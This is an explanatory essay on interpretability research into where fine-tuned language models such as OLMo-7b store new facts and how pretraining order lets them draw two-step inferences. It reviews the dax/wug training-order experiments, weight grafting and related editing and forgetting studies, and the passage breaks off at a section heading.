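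One of their results fits less well. Editing the deeper MLPs helped a lot when they used two-step prompts to make the edit (28.38% on a mixed set of questions, against 15.94% for early edits alone), but very little when they used plain statements of the fact (17.69%). Yet when Feng and colleagues trained the last eight layers of OLMo-7b on plain statements alone, the model did very well on SECOND-HOP. The difference may come from the method, since fine-tuning can change attention heads as well as MLPs, or from the scoring, since ranking the right name above 19 others is easier than producing it.

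### Swapping in the new weights one token at a time

Dynamic weight grafting is a way to check the localization without relying on gradients. In this method, Nief and colleagues swap fine-tuned weights into a pretrained model at chosen tokens.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four fairly small models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B) on invented facts about which actors had starred together. They made up 1,000 films per dataset and described each in ten ways. Then they gave each model a prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted the answer as correct if the other actor's name was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

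They found two routes to the answer. In "enrichment", only the tokens of the first actor's name get the fine-tuned weights. The co-star's identity enters the representation of that name, and the pretrained weights at the remaining tokens can carry it through to the answer. In "recall", only the last token gets the fine-tuned weights. The model processes the actor's name with the pretrained weights, which were not trained on the new film, but the last token's layers can still retrieve the co-star. Using the fine-tuned weights at both places nearly restores the fine-tuned model's accuracy, whereas using them everywhere except these two places leaves it near zero.

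The last token of that prompt is "with", so the effect might have come from the preposition rather than its position. Nief and colleagues therefore tried a question that ends in "An actor named", and the last token mattered just as much. They got similar but weaker results when they fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after the model was.

To find out which parts of the last token's computation matter, researchers compared a model that had learned the kind of task but not the tested facts with one that had learned both. Models trained on a relationship in one direction usually can't reverse it, so the researchers trained the first model only on sentences with Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett, for example, and the second on both orders. Moving weights from the second model into the first showed that the new facts were mostly in the MLPs and in the matrix that combines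 the outputs of the attention heads. In Gemma and Llama, the last quarter of the layers was enough to recover most of the accuracy.

Both studies find new facts stored at the entity's tokens and, at the last token, in the late MLPs and part of attention. Enrichment corresponds to what OLMo-7b does with a FIRST-HOP fact, and recall to what it does with a SECOND-HOP fact. The two routes also explain why OLMo-7b could learn every fact with either block of layers frozen. But Nief and colleagues tested only one-step questions, so they can't confirm that each route supports a different kind of inference. They also swapped all the layers at the actor's name, so they didn't test which layers store the fact there.

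The two studies disagree somewhat about the parts that read the fact. In Feng and colleagues' account, fine-tuning makes no important change to the upstream components. Nief and colleagues found that recall works only if attention, both at the actor's name and at the last token, has already been fine-tuned on sentences of the same form. The amount of training could explain this difference. OLMo-7b had about two dozen weight updates, whereas Nief and colleagues' models had up to about 20,000, enough to learn new ways of reading as well as new facts.

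The training recipe also affects how well each route works by itself. Enrichment and recall each became weaker when Nief and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth and mixed in ordinary text, although the overall pattern stayed the same. Findings about where a fine-tuned model stores its facts may therefore not hold for the same model trained with other settings.

### Does fine-tuning put facts in the wrong place?

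Two studies from 2026 give a less favorable picture of ordinary fine-tuning. Shi taught three models false facts about real people and things, such as a new citizenship, then asked questions that used the new fact as the first step, such as who the head of state of the person's country was. The models answered only about 30% of these correctly, compared with 51% to 54% when the questions relied on the original facts. When the new fact was the second step, they answered 81% to 89% correctly. Feng and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with OLMo-7b perfect on FIRST-HOP and weaker on SECOND-HOP.

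Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning stores the new fact close to the output, as a word to output, while the second step of an inference starts using the bridge in the middle layers. At those layers, the representation of the phrase that refers to the person's country is no closer to "Japan" after fine-tuning than before. When Shi replaced it with the original model's representation of the country's name, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from at most 28% to about 55%. The components for the second step were evidently still there but lacked the right input. This supports the idea that downstream components exist before fine-tuning, but it also suggests that fine-tuning often fails to provide the input they need.

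Differences in training probably explain some of the conflict. Shi trained a separate copy of the model on each changed fact (or small group of facts) for 40 epochs, which made the models overuse the new answer. They got most questions about the same relation wrong when they concerned other people or things, even though the original model had answered them correctly. A model that says "Japan" whenever citizenship comes up will do well on questions whose answer is "Japan" and badly on questions that ask for the head of state. OLMo-7b had to learn 20 facts at once, so repeating one new answer would not have helped it.

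The scoring also matters, because the FIRST-HOP measure can't detect one kind of error. Shi's models gave the bridge itself, such as "Japan", in a quarter to a half of their errors on head-of-state questions, but FIRST-HOP's 20 candidates are all languages. OLMo-7b's perfect rank therefore shows that information about the right language reaches the output, but not that the model would say "Japanese".

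Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, set a harder task by teaching models both steps, using facts from biomedical and academic databases. Their models memorized nearly all of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions correctly. They then copied the head entity's representation from one layer to another while the model was answering. For Qwen2.5-7B on the biomedical facts, this raised accuracy from 12% to 50%, compared with 19% when they copied in the representation from an unrelated fact. The 50% is an upper limit because they chose the most effective layers after seeing the results.

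The best layers to copy from fell into an early group and a late group, and the best layers to copy into were always in the middle. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores facts in early and late layers, but that these facts often don't reach the middle layers, where the model does its reasoning. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' claim that a fact is stored in several places, but not with their claim that the early copy is ready to use. The task may have been easier for OLMo-7b because it could already do one of the two steps well.

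### What this means for editing facts

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to know where a model stores a fact before trying to change it. Meng and colleagues, who introduced the editing method ROME in 2022, chose to edit early MLPs because of causal tracing, which garbles the subject of a sentence and checks which restored activations bring back the right answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, applied ROME to 652 facts in GPT-J and found that it worked almost equally well at every layer they tried except the last. The tracing results explained only 0.1% more of the variation in success than the choice of layer did alone. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, go further and argue that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behavior, since the best edits at random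 places can work as well as retraining the whole model. Feng and colleagues answer that location matters because it determines which inferences the model can draw from the fact. I think both sides are right about what they measured. Hase and colleagues checked whether the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt and its paraphrases without changing its answers about similar subjects, but they did not test two-step inferences. All the partly frozen versions of OLMo-7b would look equally good on a test like theirs. Feng and colleagues also recommend editing a fact at every point in the model, but their results support this less well, because they did not try any editing method and because training every layer of OLMo-7b gave a worse SECOND-HOP rank than training only the last eight.

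## How could pretraining prepare a model to use facts it has not yet met?

Freezing and resetting layers shows where OLMo-7b stores a new fact and which layers can use it, but not how those layers became able to use it. Feng and colleagues think the layers develop this ability during pretraining, when the model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned.

Suppose the pretraining text mentions that Anna Weber lives in Madrid, and training stores this in the weights. Later, the model reaches a sentence saying that people in Anna Weber's city speak Spanish. A large shuffled corpus will contain many such pairs by chance. The model gives "Spanish" too low a probability, so training adjusts the weights to raise it. Training could do this by storing the sentence as another fact about Anna Weber, or by using the fact already stored. In the second case, the middle layers already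 produce "Madrid" from her name, and later layers learn to turn "Madrid" into "Spanish".

The second adjustment will also work for anyone else whose city the model has stored in the same way, including a person who first appears in fine-tuning, because it depends little on Anna Weber herself. The arbitrary encoding of a new fact then doesn't prevent the model from using it, as long as pretraining stored earlier facts in the same form.

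If the sentence about Spanish comes first, the model has no city stored for Anna Weber, so the later layers have nothing to convert and the model can only memorize the sentence.

### Why a model would not just memorize

A linear sketch shows how the second adjustment can win even though memorizing is always possible. Suppose a late layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. For person *i*, let the input be *n*ᵢ + *c*, where *n*ᵢ is a vector specific to that person and *c* is a vector for the person's city. Let all these vectors have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. One training step on the person's implication adds roughly *ηa*(*n*ᵢ + *c*)ᵀ to *W*, where *η* is the learning rate and *a* is the output direction that makes the right answer more probable. After one step on each of four people who live in the same city, the total change is

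Δ*W* = *ηa*(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + *n*₄ + 4*c*)ᵀ.

Now the model learns that a fifth person lives there too. The layer's input for that person is *n*₅ + *c*, so its output shifts by 4*ηa* toward the right answer, although the layer never trained on the fifth person's implication. For the first person the shift is 5*ηa*, and only *ηa* of that depends on the name.

If the same four steps happen before the model knows where anyone lives, the inputs are only the name vectors, and the change is *ηa*(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + *n*₄)ᵀ. This change still helps with the four people in the training data, adding *ηa* to the output for each, but it adds nothing for the fifth.

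Real layers aren't linear, and earlier layers can also memorize, so the ratio probably won't be exactly four to one. But in a real corpus, too, the same city appears with many different names, so training strengthens the connection from the city more often than the connection from any one name.

The sketch assumes that *c* appears in the layer's input, which is not always true of facts a model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models that could recite invented biographies almost perfectly, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. The models answered almost no questions about the other half. Mehri and Schütze, who taught models labels such as "crab" for Paris, got more varied results. Their models all learned every training label, whether or not they had used the underlying fact, so whether they had used it could be tested only on held-out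 places such as Munich. Within each model, success on held-out places correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 across relations with how well a linear classifier had been able to read the fact. The mistakes fit this pattern too, since when a model gave Munich the label for Asia, "Asia" was more often among the linear classifier's top guesses for Munich than among the pretrained model's own answers.

This is good evidence that models learn to read out stored facts when the facts are easy to read. It covers only part of the hypothesis, because the models knew where Munich was before they learned any labels. In the case Feng and colleagues care about, the model learns the conversion first and the new person's city afterwards.

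### Dax and wug

To test the hypothesis, Feng and colleagues needed a kind of implication that no model had met in pretraining. They assigned an animal at random to each of their 20 cities, so that Tokyo might go with the tiger, and invented two relations. "Dax" links a person to a city and "wug" links a person to that city's animal. If John Doe dax Tokyo, then John Doe wug the tiger. (The prompts listed in the paper's appendix use "zong is the" where the main text has "wug the".)

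They then trained OLMo-7b on the dax facts and wug implications of 80 invented people. They call this phase continued pretraining because it imitates including such sentences in the original corpus. Next they fine-tuned the model on the dax facts of 20 other people, whose cities came from the same set, and measured the mean rank of the right animal for them. The model never trained on these 20 people's animals.

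The experiment compares three orders for the 80 training people:

| Order | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts-first | Training facts | Training implications | Test facts |
| Implications-first | Training implications | Training facts | Test facts |
| Joint | Training facts and implications, shuffled together | (none) | Test facts |

The order claim is therefore that the model must know a fact about a training person by the time it trains on that fact's implication. The fact and its implication need not be close together in the text. The claim does not concern when the model learns the test facts, which come last in every run.

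Each model was trained on every training sentence eight times, in batches of eight. With 80 facts and 80 implications, the two sequential orders each took 80 weight updates on facts and 80 on implications, and the joint order took 160 mixed updates. The test facts added about two dozen updates.

All three models learned the training facts and implications. But when they then learned the test facts, the facts-first and joint models became much better at ranking the test people's animals than the implications-first model did.

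The joint result is what the hypothesis predicts. The model sees every fact during the first of the eight passes, so it sees each implication at least seven times after first seeing the corresponding fact. Ordinary pretraining is probably closest to this order, at least for facts that recur. A corpus with all the implications before all the facts is artificial, but it is useful because the model has not yet stored those facts and so can't read them out when it trains on the implications.

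Feng and colleagues think the result challenges a common statistical view of training, in which optimization searches a family of possible models for one that fits the data. The three runs used the same sentences the same number of times, and all three models fit them, but the models generalized differently. What a model learns from a sentence seems to depend on what it has already learned.

### How strong is the effect?

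The strict form of the prediction, given in the paper's abstract, is that a model can learn extractive structures "only if facts precede their implications". The results are less clear-cut, since even the OLMo-7b model trained on implications first gets slightly better at predicting the test people's animals as it learns their cities. Feng and colleagues attribute this to an "additional, unknown mechanism".

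They repeated the experiment with Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b, over the same range of training settings as before. Facts-first training gave better results than implications-first training in some settings and similar results in others. In some of the settings with similar results, both orders still produced real generalization, so the unknown mechanism may matter more in these models than in OLMo-7b.

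In OLMo-7b, the size of the order effect also depends on the learning rate and the length of continued pretraining, although training on implications first gives the worst results in most of the settings that Feng and colleagues tried. The differences mostly run in the same direction in all four models, which is stronger evidence than a single favorable plot would be, given how many settings there are. Together, the results support the claim that learning facts before their implications helps, often by a lot, but not the claim that a model can't generalize otherwise.

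The generalization that remains under implications-first training also makes the order effect harder to interpret. If another process produces part of it, that process may also operate under facts-first training, and components that learned to read out cities would then explain only part of the facts-first models' success. One candidate is gradient descent's general bias toward low-rank solutions, which could link cities and animals regardless of training order.

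Another test could show more directly what the second phase of training builds. Dax and wug are both invented relations, and each of the 20 cities is paired with one of 20 animals, so only Feng and colleagues' labels make dax the fact and wug the implication. If the hypothesis is right, an implications-first model, which learns the animals before the cities, should learn to read out the animals when it trains on the cities, and to convert tiger to Tokyo. After learning a new person's animal, it should then be able to infer the person's city. Feng and colleagues didn't report this test. Success would show that the implications-first model had also built reading components, but for inferring cities from animals, whereas they tested whether it could infer animals from cities.

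### Could later training have erased the machinery?

The implications-first model might instead have failed because the 80 updates on facts damaged something useful it had learned from the implications. In the facts-first order, training on the test facts comes directly after training on the implications.

Training on new facts can make a model forget earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) added twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B in sequence. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. Retention depended much more on the later training than on how the model had learned the earlier fact. The dax facts look like the more destructive kind, since each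 is one fixed sentence that the model sees eight times.

The model also got worse at using facts. After the twenty varied sets of examples, O'Neill and colleagues put other invented facts in the prompt and asked questions that required the model to apply them or combine them with other knowledge. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. This result is closer to the evidence needed to support the objection, because the model did worse even with the relevant fact in the prompt.

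However, much of the forgetting in that study came from interference by recent answers. When the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements, 68.8% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. The typical fact in this group had kept 69% of the log-probability it gained in its original training. O'Neill and colleagues trained on one fact at a time, which encourages this kind of error, whereas Feng and colleagues trained on 80 mixed together. Also, the candidate answers are all animals, so a mere tendency to answer with cities would not have worsened the implications-first model's mean rank.

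The objection could still be right, even though the facts-first models also train on dax facts after their implications, namely the test facts, and generalize anyway. Their success shows only that a little fact training doesn't destroy the machinery. By the time of the test, the facts-first model has had about two dozen updates on facts since its last implication, while the implications-first model has had more than a hundred. The additional updates could do serious damage even if the first two dozen do too little to notice.

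A related experiment suggests that such machinery can survive much longer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw each fact in five forms, such as "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer, and the other saw only statements like "The capital of A is B". Both copies then received the same 1,200 training updates, using only statements about 1,000 new countries. Afterwards both could complete the statements almost perfectly. When prompted with a list item such as "- Capital of X:", a form neither had trained on, the first copy gave the right capital 97.7% of the time and the second never did.

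Whatever the first copy had learned about retrieving capitals lasted through 1,200 updates on plain statements and worked for countries that were new to it. This supports the part of the hypothesis that says machinery trained on old facts can work on new ones. The old facts didn't even have to involve the same relation, since a model trained earlier on currencies later answered 90% of the list prompts about capitals. But this task is easier than the dax task, because the model only has to return the stored capital without converting it into something else. Jang and colleagues also mixed ordinary text into the training, which may have protected what the model had already learned.

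The dax data also make it doubtful that training on implications alone creates much for later fact training to erase. As a control for their weight grafts, Feng and colleagues trained a model only on implications and added the resulting weight change to a model that knew a different set of dax facts. The mean rank on the implications of those facts fell only from 9.13 to 8.38, even though there was no later fact training to erase anything. However, adding two weight changes together is not the same as training on one set of sentences after the other.

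Two further runs would settle which explanation is right. In one, the model would learn facts, then implications, then the dax facts of 80 further people, and finally the test facts. The added facts need to be about new people because a model makes few errors on facts it already knows, so repeating the old ones would hardly change the weights. This model would have as much fact training after its last implication as the implications-first model has. If it still generalized well, overwriting could not explain the order effect. In the other run, the model would learn only the training implications and then the test facts. It should do well if the overwriting explanation is right and badly if Feng and colleagues' hypothesis is right.

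Until someone does this, overwriting could explain part of the gap between the orders. It is unlikely to explain most of the gap, given the grafting control and how long retrieval lasted in Jang and colleagues' models.

### The optimizer reset

Feng and colleagues reset the optimizer between the two phases of the sequential orders. Their optimizer, Adam, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. After a reset both averages start from zero, and Adam corrects for this at the first step, so that a gradient *g* moves the weight by about

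*η* · *g*/|*g*|,

which is the full learning rate in one direction or the other. Even weights with very small gradients move by this amount, so the start of the second phase might disturb what the model learned in the first.

The optimizer reset can't by itself explain why implications-first does worse than facts-first, since both orders include the same reset at the same point. It could still contribute if it disrupts newly learned implications more than newly learned facts. It also complicates the comparison with the joint order, which has no second phase and so no reset. Jang and colleagues also started their second stage with a fresh optimizer, and the retrieval skills from their first stage survived. Training on facts and implications in sequence without a reset would be a simple check. It would also be closer to real pretraining, where the optimizer normally keeps its averages from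 one batch to the next.

### One wording, twenty cities and a model that already knew a lot

Every dax fact has the same wording, and so does every implication. This is true in all three orders, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it makes it harder to tell what the models learned. Jang and colleagues found that retrieval can depend heavily on the last few words of a prompt. They tested the copy that had trained only on statements with sixteen differently worded requests. It answered correctly 2% of the time when only the final word matched the training sentence, and 97% of the time when the final four words matched. A dax model might likewise find the right animal after the exact phrase it trained on but fail when the question is worded differently.

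More varied text could weaken or strengthen the order effect. If overwriting causes part of the effect, varied wording should weaken it, since O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples damage earlier facts much less. But varied wording might also make the stored cities easier to read, which would increase the benefit of learning the facts first.

The test set is also small, with 20 people, and some of them share surnames with people in the training set, as Tyler King does with Abigail King. The pairings are random, so a shared surname gives no useful information, but a model that has partly memorized Abigail King's animal may be more likely to predict the same animal for Tyler King. Using five random seeds reduces some of this noise.

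The test people have the same 20 cities as the training people. They have to, because no model could guess an arbitrary animal for a new city, but this means the new components could be little more than a table of 20 cities and their animals. In the two-step inference, the person is the head entity, the city is the bridge and the animal is the tail. The new fact supplies the first step, as in FIRST-HOP, and continued pretraining supplies the second. So the experiment tests how downstream components form, but not how upstream components do, such as those that get from the Senso-ji Temple to Tokyo before the model can look up a new mayor.

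OLMo-7b was also nearly at the end of its pretraining when the experiment began. Its perfect score on FIRST-HOP shows that it could already store a new person's city in a form that later layers could use, so continued pretraining only had to teach it one more way to use a city. A model starting from random weights has to develop a usable way of storing cities at the same time as the components that read them. The dax experiment can't show whether the order of facts and implications has the same effect at that stage.

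## Can the learned machinery be moved to a model that knows different facts?

In facts-first training, the model first learns 80 dax facts, which each pair a person with a city, and then 80 wug implications, which each pair the same person with that city's animal. If extractive structures form when a model is trained on implications of facts it already knows, the second phase should build components that turn a city into its animal. The weight change from that phase should then include the step from Tokyo to the tiger, for example, and this step should still work in a model that has learned different dax facts. If the second phase only memorized which person goes with which animal, its weight change will contain only those pairings.

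Feng and colleagues test this prediction with a weight graft, which means adding the weight change from one training run to a model trained on different data. Nief and colleagues used a different technique, dynamic weight grafting, which swaps in weights at chosen tokens.

### Five steps

Feng and colleagues make a second set of facts, F′, by randomly giving new cities to the 80 training people in the first set, F. They call F′ and its implications "counterfactual". Each city keeps the same animal in both sets. For example, F might pair one of the people, Abigail King, with Tokyo, whose animal is the tiger, while F′ might pair her with Nairobi, whose animal is the zebra.

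1. Train OLMo-7b on F, including "Abigail King dax Tokyo". Call the resulting weights *W*(F).
2. Train that model further on the implications of F, including "Abigail King wug the tiger". This gives *W*(F, Impl F).
3. Subtract *W*(F) from *W*(F, Impl F), which leaves the weight change from the second phase.
4. Train a fresh copy of OLMo-7b on F′, including "Abigail King dax Nairobi", to get *W*(F′).
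5. Add the difference from step 3 to this copy:

*W*(graft) = *W*(F′) + *W*(F, Impl F) − *W*(F).

It helps to write *W* for the original weights, *A* and *A*′ for the changes from learning F and F′, and *B* for the change from learning the implications. Then *W*(F) = *W* + *A* and *W*(F, Impl F) = *W* + *A* + *B*, so the grafted model is

*W*(graft) = *W* + *A*′ + *B*.

Removing *A* also removes the original facts. No training run contained the sentence "Abigail King wug the zebra". The link between Abigail King and Nairobi can come only from *A*′, and the link between Nairobi and the zebra only from *B*, because F′ contains no animals. If the grafted model ranks the zebra highly for her, it must be combining the two links.

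The test is harder than the paper's example, in which the counterfactual fact is about a new person, Jane Doe. The test keeps the same names, so any memorized link from "Abigail King" to the tiger competes with the zebra as the answer.

### The control and the result

For comparison, Feng and colleagues train the original OLMo-7b on the implications of F without teaching it the facts. They add this weight change, *C*, to the same counterfactual model:

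*W*(control) = *W* + *A*′ + *C*.

The model that supplies *C* has no stored city to convert, so its weight change should carry the tiger but not the zebra. These are the mean ranks (guessing gives 9.5):

| OLMo-7b | Counterfactual facts (Nairobi) | Counterfactual implications (zebra) | Original implications (tiger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grafting | 0.00 | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| After the graft | 0.10 | 1.13 | 3.30 |
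| After the control graft | 0.32 | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The graft improves the rank of the counterfactual animal from 9.13 to 1.13, while the control graft barely changes it. The control fails because it lacks the step from city to animal, not simply because it is incompatible with the new model. It transfers the original animals almost perfectly and does little damage to the counterfactual facts.

No training follows either graft, so overwriting can't explain the gap between 1.13 and 8.38, though it might explain part of the training-order effect. So in OLMo-7b, learning the implications changes the weights differently when the model already knows the facts, and part of that change works with facts the donor model never learned.

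The original animals also improve, from 8.55 to 3.30. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model partly memorized the implications while it was learning to derive them. The earlier linear sketch, in which each training step links both the person's name and the city to the answer, predicts this mixture. With 80 people and 20 cities, about four people share each city. After the graft, Abigail King's name adds one unit of support for the tiger, and "Nairobi" adds four units for the zebra, one from each person whom F had paired with Nairobi, so the zebra should come first and the tiger second. In the control, training linked animals only to names, so the tiger gets one unit and the zebra gets none.

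The tiger could also come back through Tokyo. Training on the implications might have strengthened the link from Abigail King to Tokyo, and the grafted model could then get from Tokyo to the tiger. The grafted models' ranks on the original facts, given in the paper's appendix, make this unlikely. With the same learning rate and number of epochs as in the main experiment, the mean rank of the original cities is 9.1 before the graft and 8.4 after it, still close to chance. If Tokyo had come back strongly, it should have ranked just behind Nairobi. Most of the support for the tiger therefore seems to come directly from Abigail King's name.

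### Other settings and other models

The figures in the table above look like they come from a single run, because each one is a possible average over 80 questions. The appendix gives five-seed averages for all four models, at the same 16 combinations of learning rate and training length as the earlier experiments. At the main OLMo-7b setting (a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and eight epochs), these averages are 1.7 for the counterfactual animals and 3.4 for the original ones. The effect is still large, but the counterfactual animals' lead is somewhat smaller than in the main table.

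At other learning rates the lead mostly disappears. The counterfactual animals rank better than the original ones in only 5 of OLMo-7b's 16 settings, and the margin is clear in only three, all at 3 × 10⁻⁶. In Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b, the original animals rank better after the graft in all 48 settings. The table below shows OLMo-7b at each learning rate with eight epochs, and each of the other models at the setting where its counterfactual rank is best.

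| Model | Learning rate | Epochs | Graft: original | Graft: counterfactual | Control: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| OLMo-7b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| OLMo-7b | 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| OLMo-7b | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3-8b | 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2-7b | 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

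Whether the experiments show the grafting effect in all four models, as the paper's abstract says, depends on how the effect is defined. Feng and colleagues predict that a grafted model will generalize to the counterfactual implications "instead of" the original ones. Only OLMo-7b does this, and only in a narrow range of settings. A weaker prediction is that the graft should help with the counterfactual implications more than the control does. In all four models it does so at some learning rates, often by a wide margin.

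The weaker test is better for deciding whether any machinery moved. Only one animal can come first, so if a graft carried both the conversion and the memorized answers perfectly, one animal would rank 0 and the other 1, and the order would depend on which signal was slightly stronger. In the linear sketch, the tiger outranks the zebra if the city's vector is too short. If the vector has length *s* instead of 1, "Nairobi" gives the zebra 4*s*² units of support, because the length counts once when the link forms and again when the model uses it. Below *s* = 0.5, this is less than the one unit the tiger gets from the name, even though the conversion is still there. A real model could likewise represent everyone's city well enough to complete the dax sentences, but too weakly in the layers that learn the animals.

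Some settings fail even the weaker test. For Gemma 2-9b at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with four epochs, the graft gives a rank of 0.33 for the original animals and 8.6 for the counterfactual ones, close to the control's 0.79 and 8.9. Yet the model had learned its dax facts almost perfectly before the graft, with a mean rank of 0.045. Either the second phase built almost no conversion, or the conversion stopped working when it was moved. If the first explanation is right, knowing a fact before its implication is not enough for the machinery to form. Comparing each graft with how well its donor model infers new people's animals would help decide between these explanations.

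At the highest learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, the graft can also damage the facts it is supposed to work on. In Gemma 2-9b with eight epochs, it worsens the rank of the counterfactual cities from 0.72 to 7.3. A model that can't recall a city can't draw inferences from it, so these settings provide little evidence about the machinery. Such damage is a known risk of adding weight changes together. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) attributes it to interference between conflicting updates, and warns that it is worst when the two models' weights have moved far apart. Feng and colleagues' models all start from the same checkpoint and train on very similar sentences, so the conditions for combining their weight changes are about as favorable as possible.

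### Does the graft change the right components?

If the graft carries downstream components, they should be the same ones that a model trained facts-first uses when it learns about someone new. To check this, Feng and colleagues fine-tune the model with weights *W*(F, Impl F) on the facts about the 20 test people and compute each component's downstream score on those people's implications. They then treat the graft as a training update, from *W*(F′) to *W*(graft), and compute each component's informative score on the counterfactual implications. A component that learned to turn Nairobi into the zebra should have a high downstream score, because it already had that ability before fine-tuning and only its input is new, and a high informative score, because the graft has just changed its weights.

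The correlation between the two scores is positive and statistically significant, but weak. The squared correlation (*r*²) is 0.10 for MLPs and 0.07 for attention heads, so one score accounts for a tenth or less of the variation in the other. Feng and colleagues say in the published paper that the check shows that the weight change carries the downstream structures. They were more cautious in their earlier draft, where they wrote that the two measures "do not align perfectly".

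A strong correlation was unlikely. OLMo-7b could already move information about a city from a person's name to the end of the prompt, so the components that do this can have high downstream scores even if learning the animals didn't change them, in which case their informative scores for the graft would be near zero. Both scores are also linear estimates, and their errors would weaken the correlation even if the account were right. But a weak correlation could also arise if both scores merely tend to be larger in the same region, such as the late layers at the last token. A more direct check would be to graft only the components with the highest downstream scores and see whether the zebra still rises.

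### What else might the graft carry?

To answer "zebra", the grafted model must retrieve Nairobi from a prompt that ends in "wug the", although it learned the city from a sentence with "dax". It must then map Nairobi to the zebra. The second phase of training could have taught the donor model both skills, and the experiment measures only their combined effect.

Jang and colleagues show that a model can learn the skill of retrieving facts separately from the facts themselves. They trained a model on lines such as "Capital of A: B" in which every capital was wrong, then taught it new capitals using only plain statements. It retrieved the new capitals from two unfamiliar kinds of prompt 68% of the time on average, compared with 1% for a model that had seen only statements in both stages. In another experiment, they took a model trained only on statements and added a fixed vector to its activations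 just before the answer. This raised its accuracy on list prompts from 0% to 92%, and a vector derived from birth years worked almost as well for capitals (91%).

So *B* may include a general ability to answer wug prompts from stored facts, as well as the table of cities and animals. Retrieval alone can't explain the result in OLMo-7b, because the pairing of Nairobi with the zebra is arbitrary and the model still has to get it from *B*. The control also trained on wug prompts, and it left the counterfactual animals near chance. But weak retrieval could partly explain why the graft works less well in the other three models. Giving the grafted model the wug prompt and ranking the 20 cities as possible answers would show whether Nairobi is available at that point.

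Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, use the same subtraction and addition to move a broader skill. They first train a model on a set of documents, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to answer questions about them from memory. They add the weight change from this second stage to a copy of the model trained on different documents. On questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9%. On a test of using software tools, adding the weight change from training on movie tools alone improved the success rate in all 20 other categories, from 21.9% to 32.2% on average. All these experiments used versions of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B.

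Tang and colleagues also ran into the memorization problem. When they increased the source documents from 50 to 100 in one round of training, accuracy on single passages fell from 50.8% to 49.9%. They attribute this to the skill becoming tied to particular documents. Accuracy reached 56.9% when they used two rounds with 50 different documents each, starting the second round from the skill learned in the first. The advantage of two rounds was much smaller or absent when the model had to learn hundreds or thousands of passages at once.

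The same remedy might give a cleaner graft in the dax experiment. Feng and colleagues could train on several random assignments of people to cities, one after another, while keeping each city's animal fixed. Abigail King would then be paired with a different animal in most rounds, while Nairobi would always be paired with the zebra. If the results in Llama, Gemma and Qwen are weaker because memorized answers mask a real conversion from city to animal, this training should make the counterfactual animals rank highest.

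## Do other experiments agree that training order matters?

The training order in these experiments involves three things: the training facts, the questions or implications about those facts, and the test facts. In the dax experiment, Feng and colleagues found that OLMo-7b generalized better when it learned the training facts before their implications. They always taught the test facts last. Several other experiments look similar but mainly change when the model learns the test facts.

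In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and on questions about half of them, then asked the models about the other half. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) taught Pythia-2.8B that random strings were aliases of famous people.

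The numbers under the three middle headings are training phases. Items with the same number in a row share a phase.

| Experiment | Training facts | Questions or implications about them | Test facts | Result on the test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dax, facts-first | 1 | 2 | 3 | Good |
| Dax, joint | 1 | 1 | 2 | Good |
| Dax, implications-first | 2 | 1 | 3 | Much weaker |
| Biographies, two-stage | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9.7% correct |
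| Biographies, two-stage, five reworded and shuffled versions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 96.6% correct |
| Biographies, mixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 86.6% correct |
| Films, standard method | 1 | 2 | 1 | 30.3% correct |
| Films, pre-instruction-tuning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 45.4% correct |
| Aliases | 1 | 1 | 2 | Depends on a tag in the text |

The tasks differ too. The text contains the answers to the questions about biographies and films, such as who edited *Oppenheimer*, so the model only has to retrieve them. To answer the dax and alias questions, the model must also convert the retrieved fact into something else.

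### Facts-first training can fail

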